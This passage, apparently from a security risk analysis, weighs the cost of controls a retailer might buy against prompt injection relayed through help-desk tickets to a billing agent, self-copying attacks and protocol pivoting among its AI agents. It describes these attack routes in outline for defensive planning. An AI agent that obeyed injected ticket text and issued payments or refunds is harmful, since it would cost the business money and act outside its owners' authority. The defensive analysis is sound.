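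The decision about A is closer. With the other risks at their middle estimates, A breaks even when the probability of relayed injection is about 9%, and the retailer's estimate ranges from 5% to 20%. Suppose the retailer thinks 5% and 20% are equally likely. Buying A would lose about $12,700 at 5% and gain about $35,300 at 20%, for an average gain of about $11,300. A perfect study would let the retailer skip A if the figure were 5%, which would raise the average gain to about $17,600. The study would therefore be worth at most about $6,400 for a one-year decision, and a real study would be worth less because it could give the wrong answer.

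In the high case, waiting three months for the results without A would save $10,000 on the control but add $29,500 in expected losses. The retailer could instead buy A now and use the results to decide whether to renew it.

Evidence about C is worth even less once A is in place. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the annual probability of a self-copying attack is 5%, and otherwise it is 0.2%. The retailer would not buy C on those odds. If a perfect study showed that the probability was 5%, buying C would gain the retailer about $13,700. The study has a one-in-four chance of showing this, so it would be worth about $3,400.

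Some useful evidence costs far less. The retailer can search a month of tickets for text addressed to an agent and count the attempts. It can also test A on a copy of its help desk to check how much of the loss from relayed injection the control removes. The retailer has only assumed 80%, and in the middle case A has to remove about 72% to repay its cost.

### What to do now and what can wait

Some actions cost so little, or block so many routes of attack, that the retailer doesn't need better evidence to justify them. It should remove permissions and links between agents that nobody uses, and turn on protections it already pays for. It should also patch the software its agents run on, because attackers exploit ordinary flaws there. VulnCheck found that 28 of the 495 newly exploited flaws were in AI systems. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, the retailer should require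 an approval that nobody can forge just by writing text. This approval is the most valuable part of A, and the retailer may be able to buy it without the rest.

The retailer can also get part of C cheaply by saving a daily copy of its case files and deciding in advance who may disconnect an agent. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a live system can take an hour. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA likewise wants organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack.

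Message signing can wait, unless the retailer needs it for another reason or can add it for much less. Once A is in place, signing would avoid at most $3,200 a year. A full quarantine and rollback system can also wait. It loses money in the middle case, but a modest change in the estimates could make it the next purchase. A product that protects only against protocol pivoting should wait until someone demonstrates the full chain.

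### What should reopen the decision

The retailer can use the break-even points to see how much an estimate has to change before it changes the decision. With A in place, the retailer should reconsider C if it comes to believe the annual probability of a self-copying attack is above 2.7%. A confirmed hostile case on a platform its own agents use could raise its estimate that far, but another laboratory demonstration probably wouldn't unless it succeeded against the retailer's own configuration.

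Changes inside the company may matter sooner. The retailer should repeat the calculation if it gives an agent a new tool, raises the refund limit, connects many more suppliers or changes models. A higher refund limit increases the loss, each new supplier increases the chance of a false identity, and a new model may respond differently to the same injection. The retailer should also repeat the calculation if it finds a hostile ticket in its logs that was written to reach the billing agent, even if the attempt failed.

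A newly exploited flaw in the software that runs the agents needs a much faster response. On 5 August 2026, CISA added another Langflow flaw to its catalogue and gave federal agencies until 7 August to fix it. The flaw lets an outsider run code on a default installation without logging in. A company using Langflow would have had to patch it immediately, before considering whether the new risk changed its other priorities.

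News about attackers' own AI tools should change the estimates less. In its November alert, CISA said such tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets but don't change their techniques or the flaws they use. More attempts would make relayed injection more likely, so the retailer could raise the top of its probability range. But CISA did not say how many incidents it had handled, so the alert gives no basis for a particular figure. The loss from each successful attack would stay the same unless the attacker's speed left the retailer less time to limit the damage.
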